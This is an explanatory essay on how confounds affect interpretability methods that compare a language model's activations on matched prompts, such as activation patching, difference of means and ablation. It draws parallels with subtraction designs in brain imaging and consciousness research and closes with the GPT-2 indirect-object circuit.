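# Confounds in localising model behaviour by comparing activations across paired prompts

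## Comparing a network's activations on two matched prompts

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. To find where a computation happens, researchers often run the network on a critical prompt, which requires the computation, and a control prompt, which is as similar as possible but doesn't require it. They then compare the network's internal states on the two prompts, move states from one run into the other, or delete some states and check on which prompt performance drops more.

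Two prompts rarely differ in only one respect. Suppose the critical prompts are sums and the control prompts are ordinary sentences. The sums contain digits, and their answers are numbers. A part of the network that responds to digits would stand out just as clearly as a part that adds. A confound is an extra difference like this, which could produce the result even without the computation under study.

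### How a transformer turns a prompt into a next word

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that takes in a text and scores every possible next word. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers.

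Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for every token j up to and including i, mixes what it extracts from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the vector at i:

head output at i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the vector at token j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed by training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the weights A, which determine which tokens to draw from, are separate from W_V and W_O, which determine what to copy. The other part of the layer is a feed-forward network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position independently.

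Heads and MLPs add to the vector and overwrite nothing. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Written out, as in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream at one token after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum of all head and MLP outputs in layers 1 to ℓ

where h(0) is the token's initial vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the last position by one more matrix and gets a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The word "activation" covers the numbers at any single site along the way, such as the stream at one layer and token or the output of one head.

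The residual stream is a sum, so subtracting one prompt's stream from the other's removes whatever a component adds identically on both. What a component adds stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so a difference at layer 20 may have been there since layer 2. Because attention heads use only the current and earlier tokens, activations before the first changed word are identical in both runs.

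### Reading, swapping and deleting activations

The simplest thing to do with two sets of prompts is to subtract. Researchers average the activation at one site over the critical prompts, do the same for the control prompts, and take the difference of means:

d = mean activation on critical prompts − mean activation on control prompts

Researchers treat d as a direction that stands for a concept. They can measure how far a new text's activation lies along it, or add a multiple of d to the residual stream while the model writes, which pushes the output towards the concept. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) builds such directions for single words. To get from "treasury" to "bank", it has a model guess a word from the clues money, finance, teller and account, and then from money, finance, bonds and reserve. Both sets include money and finance to keep the topic the same.

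Wang and colleagues acknowledge that d isolates the concept only if the two sets differ in nothing else, and that in practice they often differ in length, syntax, answer format and the framing of the task. They therefore discard, among others, pairs whose clue lists differ in length by more than two tokens. About 130 of the 500 candidate pairs for each combination of words pass all their filters. Averaging over more prompts can't replace this filtering, because it removes the quirks of single prompts but leaves in the mean anything that regularly accompanies the critical set. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as typical confounds, and warns that some imbalance can remain even in a deliberately balanced dataset.

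A difference of means shows that activations differ, but not whether the difference affects the answer. Researchers test that with activation patching, which swaps activations between runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. In the third run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one site with the stored one. Lincroft and colleagues show a case in which swapping only the stream at the token "Tower" in layer 20 changes the model's prediction from Rome to Paris.

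Mostly the change is partial, so researchers need a scale. They take the logit difference, here the score for Paris minus the score for Rome, and compute the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes. This is the normalised recovery:

R = (patched − control) / (critical − control)

If the logit difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −2 on the Colosseum prompt and 2.5 in the patched run, then R = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. An R of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and an R of 1 means it fully restored the preference for Paris.

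R is easy to overinterpret. With the same numbers, a patch that only erased the model's preference for Rome would bring the logit difference to 0 and R to 0.33, even though no information about Paris had moved. R also becomes large when the gap in its denominator is tiny. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, 2026) patched between variants of 45 short Python programs in four models, and checked their results by excluding pairs with a gap of less than 0.1 logits.

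Some high values of R are also nearly automatic. In the task where the models had to predict a program's output, Abdelsalam and colleagues found a median best recovery of 1.01 at the edited words, around layer 2, and of 1.00 at the last token, in the late layers. The architecture all but guarantees both results, because only the edited words differ at the bottom of the network, and at the top the model's answer comes from the last token alone, a point that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, makes about a similar experiment. The experimenters could not have known beforehand that recovery at a few other tokens, with a median of one per run, would peak in between, around layers 10 and 11, at a median of 0.52.

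Researchers can also patch control activations into the critical run. They then measure how much of the original preference the patch destroys, as (critical − patched) / (critical − control). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Patching a critical activation into the control run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. Suppose component C fires only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone in the control run has no effect on C, because B still has its control value, but replacing A alone in the critical run stops C from firing. If either A or B is enough to make C fire, restoring A alone works and replacing A alone has no effect. Such redundancy is common enough to cause problems.

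Ablation does without a donor prompt. Researchers overwrite an activation with zeros, with its average over many texts or with a value from an unrelated text, and measure the damage. Damage on the critical prompts alone is poor evidence. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers one at a time and found that losing the first was catastrophic for prediction on ordinary text. Arithmetic would fail too, and nobody would conclude that the first layer is where the model adds. So the control prompts come in again, and the quantity of interest is a difference of two differences:

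D = (critical intact − critical ablated) − (control intact − control ablated)

If ablation takes accuracy on the critical prompts from 90% to 60% and on the control prompts from 95% to 85%, then D = 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. This figure is only a rough guide. If the control task is much easier than the critical one, equal damage inside the network may reduce accuracy on it less, and that alone would make D positive. A further check is to delete the same amount of the network at random, as in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), to separate the effect of losing these particular parts from the effect of losing an equal amount of the network anywhere.

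### The case for a close match

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, mainly because comparing two closely matched prompts cancels out what they share. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model has to register that the text is English, that it concerns a certain landmark, and that it states a location. Zeroing an activation can disrupt any of these. A patch changes only what differs between the two prompts, which the researcher chooses. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the sites that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the sites that register the language. If both prompts name the Colosseum but one concerns its city and the other its country, patching finds the sites that determine which fact the model retrieves.

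Researchers can compare matched prompts without first understanding the processes they share. Any one prompt triggers many processes, most of them irrelevant to the question, and a good pair triggers nearly all of them equally. The logit difference similarly removes shared effects at the output, since a component that raises the scores of all city names equally doesn't change the difference between Paris and Rome. Replacing activations with those from a real prompt is also less likely than replacing them with zeros to push the network into a state it never enters in normal use.

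This is a strong argument, and it is why researchers favour minimal pairs, prompts that differ by a word or two. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge a limitation, which is that comparing such prompts misses components that behave the same way on both, even if they are essential to the answer. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country. Minimal pairs also don't prevent the intended difference between the prompts from introducing unintended ones.

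### What the difference consists of

Those unintended differences are easier to keep apart with a formula. The difference between the activations at one site on a critical and a control prompt is a sum:

critical − control = input processing + information selection + factor of interest + response processes + interactions

Input processing encodes the prompt's words, format and length. In information selection, attention heads move content from some tokens to others. The factor of interest is the computation the researcher wants to study. Response processes prepare a particular answer, label or style of reply. The method isolates the factor of interest only if all the other terms are zero, but a pair of prompts gives only the sum of all the terms.

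What the interactions are is clearest with two factors. Let a(w, f) be the activation, where w is 1 for the critical wording and 0 for the control wording, and f is 1 if the prompt calls for the computation and 0 if it does not. Then it is always true that

a(1,1) − a(0,0) = [a(1,0) − a(0,0)] + [a(0,1) − a(0,0)] + [a(1,1) − a(1,0) − a(0,1) + a(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the wording alone, the second is the effect of the computation alone, and the third is their interaction. Suppose a unit has the value 1 on the control prompt and 3 on the critical prompt. If a prompt with the critical wording that doesn't require the computation also gives 3, and a prompt with the control wording that does require it gives 1, the whole difference of 2 comes from the wording. If both of these mixed prompts give 1, the whole difference is interaction, because the unit responds only to the combination.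 The paired experiment gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't include the mixed prompts. Psychologists use the term "pure insertion" for the assumption that adding a process leaves the others unchanged. They address its failures with factorial designs, which include the mixed prompts.

The three uses of a pair weight the terms differently. A difference of means includes everything, even differences in wording that never influence the answer. Patching and ablation exclude those differences because they measure only effects on the output. But response processes affect the output most directly, so an experiment that measures a logit difference is especially exposed to them. In the Eiffel Tower pair, the right answer changes with the landmark, so a late site with an R near 1 may contain only the next word and nothing about landmarks. Response processes can also confound a difference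 of means. If a model gets a class of questions right exactly when it outputs one particular label, the direction from failures to successes will largely be a preference for that label, as *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains for the label "contradiction".

Any of the terms can be the factor of interest in another study. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image fixed and changes only the prompt, so that a vision-language model answers either from the image (a blue strawberry, say) or from what is generally true of strawberries. The target of that experiment is information selection, so a site that encoded the colour blue regardless of the question would be a distraction.

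### Perception and attention in a language model

In experiments on people, the corresponding concerns are that two tasks may differ in what subjects perceive and in what they attend to. The words "perceive" and "attend" apply only loosely to a language model.

A language model has no senses and receives text already split into tokens, so its nearest equivalent to perception is putting those tokens back together. Lad and colleagues propose that models go through four stages: an early one that combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, a long middle one that builds up features of the text, one that converts those features into candidate next words, and a last one that sharpens the choice. Part of their evidence is that models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy when the experimenters deleted or swapped layers, with the first layer as the major exception. *Inside the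 LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses patching to study the early stage directly. It moves activations from a run in which the model has assembled a word into one in which it has not, and measures how much of the gap between the runs each patch closes. The earliest layers therefore do something like perception, and the last layers do something like response preparation. But Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can happen at once, so a site's depth is only a hint about which term it belongs to.

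"Attention" is the more misleading word of the two. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines biological attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. People can direct it from the top down, according to their goals. Lindsay finds no obvious counterpart to this top-down control in the transformer's self-attention, which lets the surrounding words influence how each word is represented. She suggests that a closer analogue is priming, in which one stimulus changes how a person processes the next. Others compare self-attention to memory retrieval. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes work that treats a head's query as a cue and the earlier tokens as competing items in memory.

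A person may concentrate harder on the critical task, but an attention head has no overall amount of attention to increase, because its weights at each position always add up to one. The prompts can change where those weights go, and therefore which content reaches the last token, so "information selection" is the better name for the term.

### Carrying information, affecting the answer, doing the computation

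Even after a researcher has dealt with every confound, three different conclusions about the site are possible: it may carry information about the factor, affect the output, or perform a specific computation that the researcher can name. Papers often move from one conclusion to the next without justifying the step. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each as a separate inference that needs its own evidence.

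Activations can carry information without affecting the output, and they can affect the output even where that information is harder to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows both in a small vision transformer trained to count black shapes in simple images. Huang and Chang trained a linear probe, a basic classifier, to read the total count from the activations at a single shape. In the final layers the probe was right more than 90% of the time, yet patching those activations no longer changed the model's answer. The probe did much worse in the middle layers, where patching did work. When they replaced a shape's activation in a one-shape image with the same shape's activation from a two-shape image, the model's answer went from 1 to 2. They saw the pattern across 20 pairs of images. This is a single toy model, but it is enough to show that a difference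 of means can be large at a site that the rest of the network ignores.

Showing that a component affects the output is not enough to show that it performs the computation. Hu and colleagues draw this warning from research on songbirds. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing evidently disturbs other regions that depend on this one, so its effect does not reveal what the region itself contributes. In neural networks, too, later components can partly compensate for a head that a researcher has removed. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda makes the related point that patching tracks where a piece of information flows, not what the network computes with it.

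In the Eiffel Tower example, a site with an R of 1 might look up the city in which a landmark stands, pass the landmark's identity to a later site that does the lookup, or pass on the finished answer from an earlier site. In all three cases, patching would change the model's answer from Rome to Paris. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they have in mind and derive from it what should change and what should stay the same. Here, researchers could patch the same activation from the Eiffel Tower run into "The Colosseum is in the country of". If the site passes on the landmark's identity, the model should now answer France. If it holds the finished answer, the patch should push the model towards Paris, even though the prompt asks for a country.

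## Subtraction in brain imaging

In the nineteenth century, long before brain imaging, the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders timed mental processes by subtracting the reaction time for one task from that for another. Phillips (2021), in *Experimental Design*, illustrates the method with three tasks. In the first, a person presses a button on seeing a light. In the second, they press it if the light is green but not if it is red. In the third, they press a left button for green and a right button for red. The second task adds the need to tell the colours apart, so subtracting the first task's reaction time from the second's should give the time this takes. The third adds a choice between two buttons, so subtracting the second task's reaction time from the third's should give the time needed to choose.

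The subtraction works only if the added process leaves the others unchanged, an assumption called pure insertion. In the second task, the person also has to decide whether to press, so even here the extra time may include more than telling red from green.

Brain researchers began using subtraction in the late 1980s with positron emission tomography (PET), and soon afterwards with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Both track neural activity indirectly, through blood flow or energy use. Shulman and Rothman (2019), in *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, estimate that a region's resting activity is roughly ten times the increase that researchers attribute to a mental process. A scan of someone naming pictures therefore reveals little until researchers subtract a second scan from it. In the early studies, they added a process to a task,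 subtracted the scan of the original task, and attributed the remaining activity to the added process. Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, call this "our first misconception".

### Recognising objects and naming them

Phillips describes an obvious series of three conditions for finding where the brain recognises objects and where it retrieves their names. In condition A people see an object and name it, in condition B they see the object and say "yes", and in condition C they say "yes" to a picture without a recognisable object. Subtracting brain activity in B from activity in A should then show where names are retrieved, and subtracting C from B should show where objects are recognised.

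But people may silently name the object in condition B without being asked. Naming then drops out of A − B and appears in B − C. Having to find a name in condition A may also make people process the object more thoroughly. In that case, A − B shows object recognition, possibly without any name retrieval.

Changing the control condition tends to replace one problem with another. If the control stimulus is very similar to the critical one, people may apply the process of interest to both. If it is very different, the two conditions differ in several processes. If researchers keep the stimulus and change only the task, the new task may change how people process the stimulus.

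Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that researchers should test for such effects instead of assuming that they don't exist. In a PET experiment, they varied object recognition and name retrieval independently. Phillips sets out the four cells of a design like this, with a for the activity of one brain region:

| | Viewing | Naming |
|---|---|---|
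| Colours | a(0,0) | a(0,1) |
| Objects | a(1,0) | a(1,1) |

The first number is 1 if there is an object to recognise, and the second is 1 if the person has to retrieve a name. The effect of recognising an object is a(1,0) − a(0,0) when people only look and a(1,1) − a(0,1) when they also name what they see. Under pure insertion the two are equal. The interaction is the amount by which they differ:

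interaction = [a(1,1) − a(0,1)] − [a(1,0) − a(0,0)]

This is the same quantity as the third bracket in the formula for paired prompts, with its terms in a different order.

Friston and colleagues found a large interaction in inferotemporal cortex, in the lower part of the temporal lobe. Recognising objects activated the region, but how strongly depended heavily on whether people also had to retrieve the object's name. Retrieving a name alone did not activate the region.

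A single subtraction would have missed this pattern. Suppose the region's activity is 10 for viewing colours, 10 for naming colours, 12 for viewing objects and 16 for naming objects. The interaction is (16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4. Researchers who compared only naming colours with viewing colours would get 0 and conclude that the region has nothing to do with names. Researchers who compared only naming objects with viewing objects would get 4 and conclude that it retrieves names in general. Each conclusion conflicts with the results from the other two conditions, which the researchers would need to scan to discover the mistake.

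Friston and colleagues recommend describing a region by both its main effects and its interactions. A main effect is one factor's effect averaged over the levels of the other. In the example, recognition adds 2 during viewing and 6 during naming, so its main effect is 4, which is not its effect in either condition.

They interpreted their interaction as evidence that inferotemporal cortex takes part in retrieving names when there is an object to name. That is plausible, but the interaction doesn't establish it. The formula is symmetrical, so the same 4 is both the effect of naming on recognition and the effect of recognition on naming. The interaction could also arise if people look harder at objects they have to name. The experiment is good evidence that pure insertion fails here, but weaker evidence about which process changed.

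The measuring instrument can also create an interaction. Suppose two factors each add 10 units of neural activity, but the scanner's signal levels off, so that 10 units give a signal of 8 and 20 units a signal of only 12. The interaction in the signal is 12 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −4, although the neural effects simply add up. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, shows that one underlying process can produce almost any pattern in a single measure if the measure or the process is non-linear. (Accuracy and probability in a language model are non-linear measures as well.)

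Finding no interaction isn't conclusive either. Henson discusses an experiment in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than a target. Their response times depended on whether the number appeared as a numeral or a word and on how far it was from the target, and the two effects were additive. Two separate processes would explain this, but so would a single process whose duration depends on a weighted sum of the two factors. Henson suggests taking two measures, for example from two brain regions, at three levels of one factor. If both measures rise from the first level to the second, but one rises and the other falls from the second to the third, a single process can't explain both. This assumes only that each measure either always rises or always falls as the output of the process increases.

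Factorial designs became standard anyway. Friston and Price wrote in 2011 that their unit had not used a design with fewer than two factors for nearly a decade. Shulman and Rothman think the reform did not go far enough, because researchers still assume a list of mental processes in advance. They argue that brain scans have not shown the clear separation between processes that such lists imply, and they would rather relate a region's total activity directly to behaviour. That avoids assuming that recognition and naming are separate processes, but it means giving up on locating each one.

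### Looking for what several comparisons share

Price and Friston (1997), in *Cognitive Conjunction*, proposed comparing several pairs of tasks that all differ in the process of interest, and looking for regions that are active in every comparison. The tasks in each pair may differ in other ways too, provided that no other difference occurs in all the pairs, so the control tasks don't have to be matched as closely as they do with a single pair. Price and Friston applied this method to name retrieval and found the same four areas active whether people named words, objects, letters or colours: three on the left side of the brain (the underside of the temporal lobe towards the back, the frontal operculum and the thalamus) and the middle of the cerebellum.

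They consider it an advantage that the method does not depend on pure insertion. For example, if retrieving a name changes how people process objects, the resulting activity should appear in the comparison with objects but not in the one with letters, so the method should exclude it.

Conjunction analysis does not remove confounds that all the pairs share. If people say a different word on every trial of the naming tasks but always the same word in the control tasks, regions that prepare varied speech will appear in every comparison, along with those that retrieve names. Conjunction analysis can also discard a region that helps with naming only when there is an object to name, as Friston and colleagues concluded about inferotemporal cortex, because the region isn't active for letters. *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore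 and Friston, 1997) therefore uses a factorial design with conjunctions to identify what the tasks have in common and interactions to identify what is specific to each.

The usual statistical test was also flawed. *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (Nichols, Brett and colleagues, 2005) pointed out that the version in SPM, a widely used analysis package, tested whether all the effects were absent. A significant result therefore meant only that at least one comparison had an effect, but researchers very often took it to mean that all of them did. With four independent comparisons and no real effects, all four will reach p = 0.47 or better about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so four results that are individually far from significant could pass as a significant conjunction. The paper showed that a valid test requires every comparison to be significant separately.

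### The dispute over localisers

Factorial designs and conjunctions both add conditions to the experiment. A functional localiser is instead meant to identify the area of interest beforehand, in a separate scan. For example, researchers show a person faces and objects and select the area that responds more to faces. They then average this area's activity in the main experiment. The best-known area of this kind is the fusiform face area, or FFA.

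In 2006, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues defended the practice in *NeuroImage* against criticism from Karl Friston and others. Friston and Henson (2006) quote the defence point by point and reply to it in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*.

Saxe and colleagues start from the fact that the same coordinates in two people may belong to areas with different functions, so an area chosen by function has more consistent properties than one chosen by position. A localiser also limits the analysis to a few areas, while a search of the whole brain involves so many comparisons that researchers have to correct for them severely. Finally, it lets researchers select an area with one set of data and measure its response with another. If they use the same data to pick the places where the response to faces exceeds the response to objects and to estimate the difference, the estimate will be too high, because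 they have partly selected for favourable noise.

Friston and Henson accept that brains differ, but say researchers can analyse each person individually without a separate scan. Researchers can also restrict a whole-brain analysis to a small area and get the same statistical power. Friston and Henson add that researchers can select places by one factor and test another. Suppose X and Y are independent measurements with equal variance. The covariance of X + Y and X − Y is then Var(X) − Var(Y) = 0, so selecting places with a high sum doesn't favour places with a high difference, at least if the noise is normally distributed. Saxe and colleagues' warning still applies to anyone who reports the size of the same difference they used for selection.

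Friston and Henson object to a separate localiser mainly because it assumes that the area responds in the same way whatever the person is doing. A standard localiser for the fusiform face area (FFA) might have people compare each picture with one they saw a few pictures earlier. If the main experiment uses another task, researchers can't test whether the preference for faces depends on the task, or separate the main effect of faces from the interaction between faces and task. Friston and Henson would therefore make the localising contrast one factor of the main experiment. They add that researchers who study a single area can't tell how specific its response is. Faces also activate occipital and superior temporal areas more than objects do, yet non-specialists typically say that the brain processes faces in the FFA.

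Saxe and colleagues object that a full factorial design multiplies the conditions, including some that nobody is interested in, and leaves fewer observations for the important ones. Friston and Henson answer that combining the localiser with the main experiment gives more data for estimating the noise. This is a good reason to combine two scans that researchers would have done anyway. It is less convincing if scanning time is fixed and each extra condition takes time from the others. In that situation a separate localiser still gives an unbiased selection, but its users have to assume that the area behaves the same way in both tasks. Friston and Henson predicted that localisers would disappear, but researchers still use them, and now apply them to language models as well.

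### Seen and unseen stimuli

Researchers also use subtraction to look for the neural basis of consciousness. They compare trials on which a person consciously sees a stimulus with trials on which the person misses it, a method the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s. They often show a picture close in time to a second one that interferes with it, and adjust the timing until people see the first picture about half the time. They then subtract the average response on unseen trials from the average response on seen trials. The picture is the same on both, so the trials are very closely matched.

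In binocular rivalry, even the moment-to-moment stimulus stays the same. Each eye gets a different image, such as a face and a house, and the person mostly sees one image for a few seconds and then the other, rather than a blend.

Even when the stimulus is constant, more than the experience may differ between trials. In *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, Paßler (2023) applies the objection to pure insertion here too, since becoming conscious of something affects and depends on other processes. In *Distilling the Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (2012), Aru and colleagues distinguished activity that precedes the experience, underlies it, or follows from it. Subtracting unseen from seen trials may leave all three.

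Paßler gives a clear example of a prerequisite from a study in which certain fast brain waves, up to 50 milliseconds before the stimulus appeared, predicted whether people would see it. The waves probably reflect how excitable the brain is at that moment, and therefore how likely it is to register something faint, since activity that precedes the stimulus can hardly be the experience of it. Expectations can act similarly, since people who have seen a picture before need less evidence to recognise it. Attention is a more difficult case because researchers disagree about whether it only helps cause an experience or is part of it.

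The consequences include much of what people do with a stimulus once they have seen it, such as holding it in memory, categorising it and judging with more confidence that it was there (Cohen et al., 2024). People do little or none of this for a stimulus they missed, so researchers who subtract missed trials from seen ones may overestimate how much of the brain is involved in the experience. In the terms used for paired prompts, the prerequisites roughly match input processing and information selection, while many of the consequences are response processes.

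### Experiments without a report

Researchers normally find out whether someone saw a stimulus by asking, which adds a report to every trial. Tsuchiya and colleagues (2015) argue in *No-Report Paradigms* that this requirement had biased the search for the neural basis of consciousness for decades. (Reports by language models about their internal states raise a related problem.) Researchers can instead find a sign of the experience that doesn't depend on asking, check it against reports, and then use it in place of them.

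Frässle and colleagues did this for binocular rivalry in 2014. They showed one eye stripes moving left and the other eye stripes moving right. People's eyes slowly follow the motion they currently see and then jump back, so the direction of the slow movement shows which stripes they are seeing. After confirming that these eye movements matched people's reports, the researchers scanned people with and without asking them to report each switch.

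They also included a replay condition, in which the image itself changed in a way that imitated rivalry. That makes four conditions, rivalry or replay, with or without reports, and the comparison of interest is again an interaction:

(rivalry − replay, with reports) − (rivalry − replay, without reports)

When participants reported what they saw, binocular rivalry produced more frontal activity than replay. When they only watched, this extra activity almost disappeared. Frässle and colleagues concluded that frontal activity relates to introspection and action, not perception.

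The conclusion goes further than the design allows. The interaction shows that the frontal activity depends on the report, but not that it consists of making the report. As Paßler points out, people also reported switches during replay, so the first subtraction removes activity that reporting causes in both conditions. The activity that disappeared must be something that reporting adds only, or more, during rivalry than during replay. Perhaps deciding when to report a switch is harder when one image gradually gives way to the other.

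One of the experimenters later qualified the conclusion. Naber and Brascamp (2015), in *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?*, call it "a bit audacious" and note that two areas in the right frontal lobe, the superior and inferior frontal gyri, remained active at switches even without reports. They also distinguish activity that accompanies a switch from activity that reflects what the person sees between switches. Frässle and colleagues measured only the activity at switches. Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, objected to their conclusion largely using evidence of activity between switches, including recordings from monkeys that gave no reports, so both findings can be right.

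### Thinking without reporting

In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, the philosopher Ned Block (2019) raised the more general objection that people who don't have to report what they see can still think about it. He calls this the "bored monkey" problem, after animals that spend hours watching stripes move up and down with nothing to do except keep their eyes still. If a monkey thinks about upward motion whenever it sees upward motion, electrodes in its frontal lobe may record the thought rather than the experience. Thoughts that change in step with the image are a confound, whereas ordinary daydreaming would only add noise.

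As a solution, Block points to a 2015 experiment by Brascamp and colleagues in which the switches gave people nothing noticeable to think about. Each eye saw a different cloud of moving dots, and all the dots changed direction every 300 milliseconds. When the clouds had different colours, people easily noticed when their perception switched from one to the other. When the colours were the same, a switch looked like any other change of direction, and people could not pick it out better than chance. The researchers confirmed that rivalry was still taking place. For example, when the clouds had different densities, people tended to report the density of one cloud and not a mixture of the two. In the fMRI scans, switches between different colours produced frontal activity, but the researchers could not detect any for switches between clouds of the same colour.

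This supports the view that frontal activity comes from noticing a change, but it depends on a null result. fMRI may be too coarse to detect a small difference between two clouds of dots, and other researchers who placed electrodes on the brains of surgical patients have found frontal activity even without reports. Block grants that fMRI may have missed something and that finer recordings could still show frontal involvement, but he replies that nothing stopped the surgical patients from thinking about what they saw. He also warns against relying on sensitivity alone, because brain regions are so widely connected that a sufficiently sensitive method might decode almost anything from anywhere.

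The control can also remove the process under study. On some versions of the higher-order theory of consciousness, a perception is conscious only if a thought about it follows. An experiment that prevents such thoughts would then prevent the experience too, and Block acknowledges that his approach would rule out these theories from the start. He therefore prefers to say that the experiment should prevent differences between the two images in the thought that follows perception, rather than prevent thought altogether. Even so, researchers need some idea of what the target process includes before they can decide that an accompanying process is a confound.

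Paßler suggests that researchers hold the experience constant and vary something else, such as the report, instead of varying the experience and trying to hold everything else constant. Any activity that changes is then not part of the experience. This method requires only that people can tell whether two vivid experiences are the same, which even sceptics about introspection mostly accept. It counts against one signal that some theorists had taken for a signature of consciousness, the P3b, which is an electrical signal over frontal and parietal areas about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. The P3b has repeatedly failed to appear when people see a stimulus without having to report it.

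The approach itself assumes that dropping the report leaves the experience unchanged. If people who only watch pay less attention and therefore see less vividly, the activity that changed may be part of the experience after all. Paßler also limits the exclusion to the activity that changed, so other activity in the same frontal regions may still be part of the experience.

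## Choosing between two names

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". "John" is the subject and appears twice, while "Mary" is the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases.

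The result is several years old, but researchers still test new methods on it because few other circuits (sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour) have been studied as closely. The task also suits the factorial designs used in brain imaging, since experimenters can change each name in the sentence separately, and the attention heads they find depend on which names they change.

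### From the repeated name to the answer

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this.

The first step takes place at the second "John", where the repetition first becomes detectable. Duplicate token heads there attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous token heads have already recorded that "John" came just before. The induction heads at the second "John" match this record and so attend to "went".

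The remaining steps happen at the last word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend mainly to the second "John" and read the information that earlier heads wrote there. Three name mover heads attend to names in the sentence and copy them to the output. The S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", so they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, which raises its score. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident. The remaining eight heads of the circuit are backups.

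To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. If the model relies on repetition, as the circuit suggests, it should make more errors when a text repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the first mention of the two names and John's gift. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of these texts, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John.

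The circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two up to 3.09 logits apart. They also didn't study the MLPs, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head's output depends on its attention weights, which determine how much it takes from each token, and on its values, which are the content it takes. Each weight depends on how well a query, computed at the token that receives the information, matches a key, computed at the token that supplies it. Patching a head's whole output changes the weights and the values together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

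To separate them, researchers can combine the weights from one prompt with the values from the other, provided the tokens line up. If o(A, V) is the head's output with the weights A and values V of the critical prompt, and A′ and V′ come from the control prompt, then

effect of where the head looks = o(A, V′) − o(A′, V′)

effect of what it finds there = o(A′, V) − o(A′, V′)

and whatever remains of the total difference is their interaction. This is the two-factor formula again, with attention and content as the factors.

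Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9 and the first "John" 0.1, and that copying "Mary" adds 1 to the logit difference while copying "John" subtracts 1. The head then contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the control prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", the weights reverse and the contribution is −0.8. The two names at the start of the sentence haven't changed, so the values are identical, and the difference of 1.6 comes entirely from where the head attends. If the control prompt instead reads "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", the weights are the same but the head copies "Tom", which affects neither "Mary" nor "John". The contribution is then 0, and the difference of 0.8 comes entirely from what the head copies.

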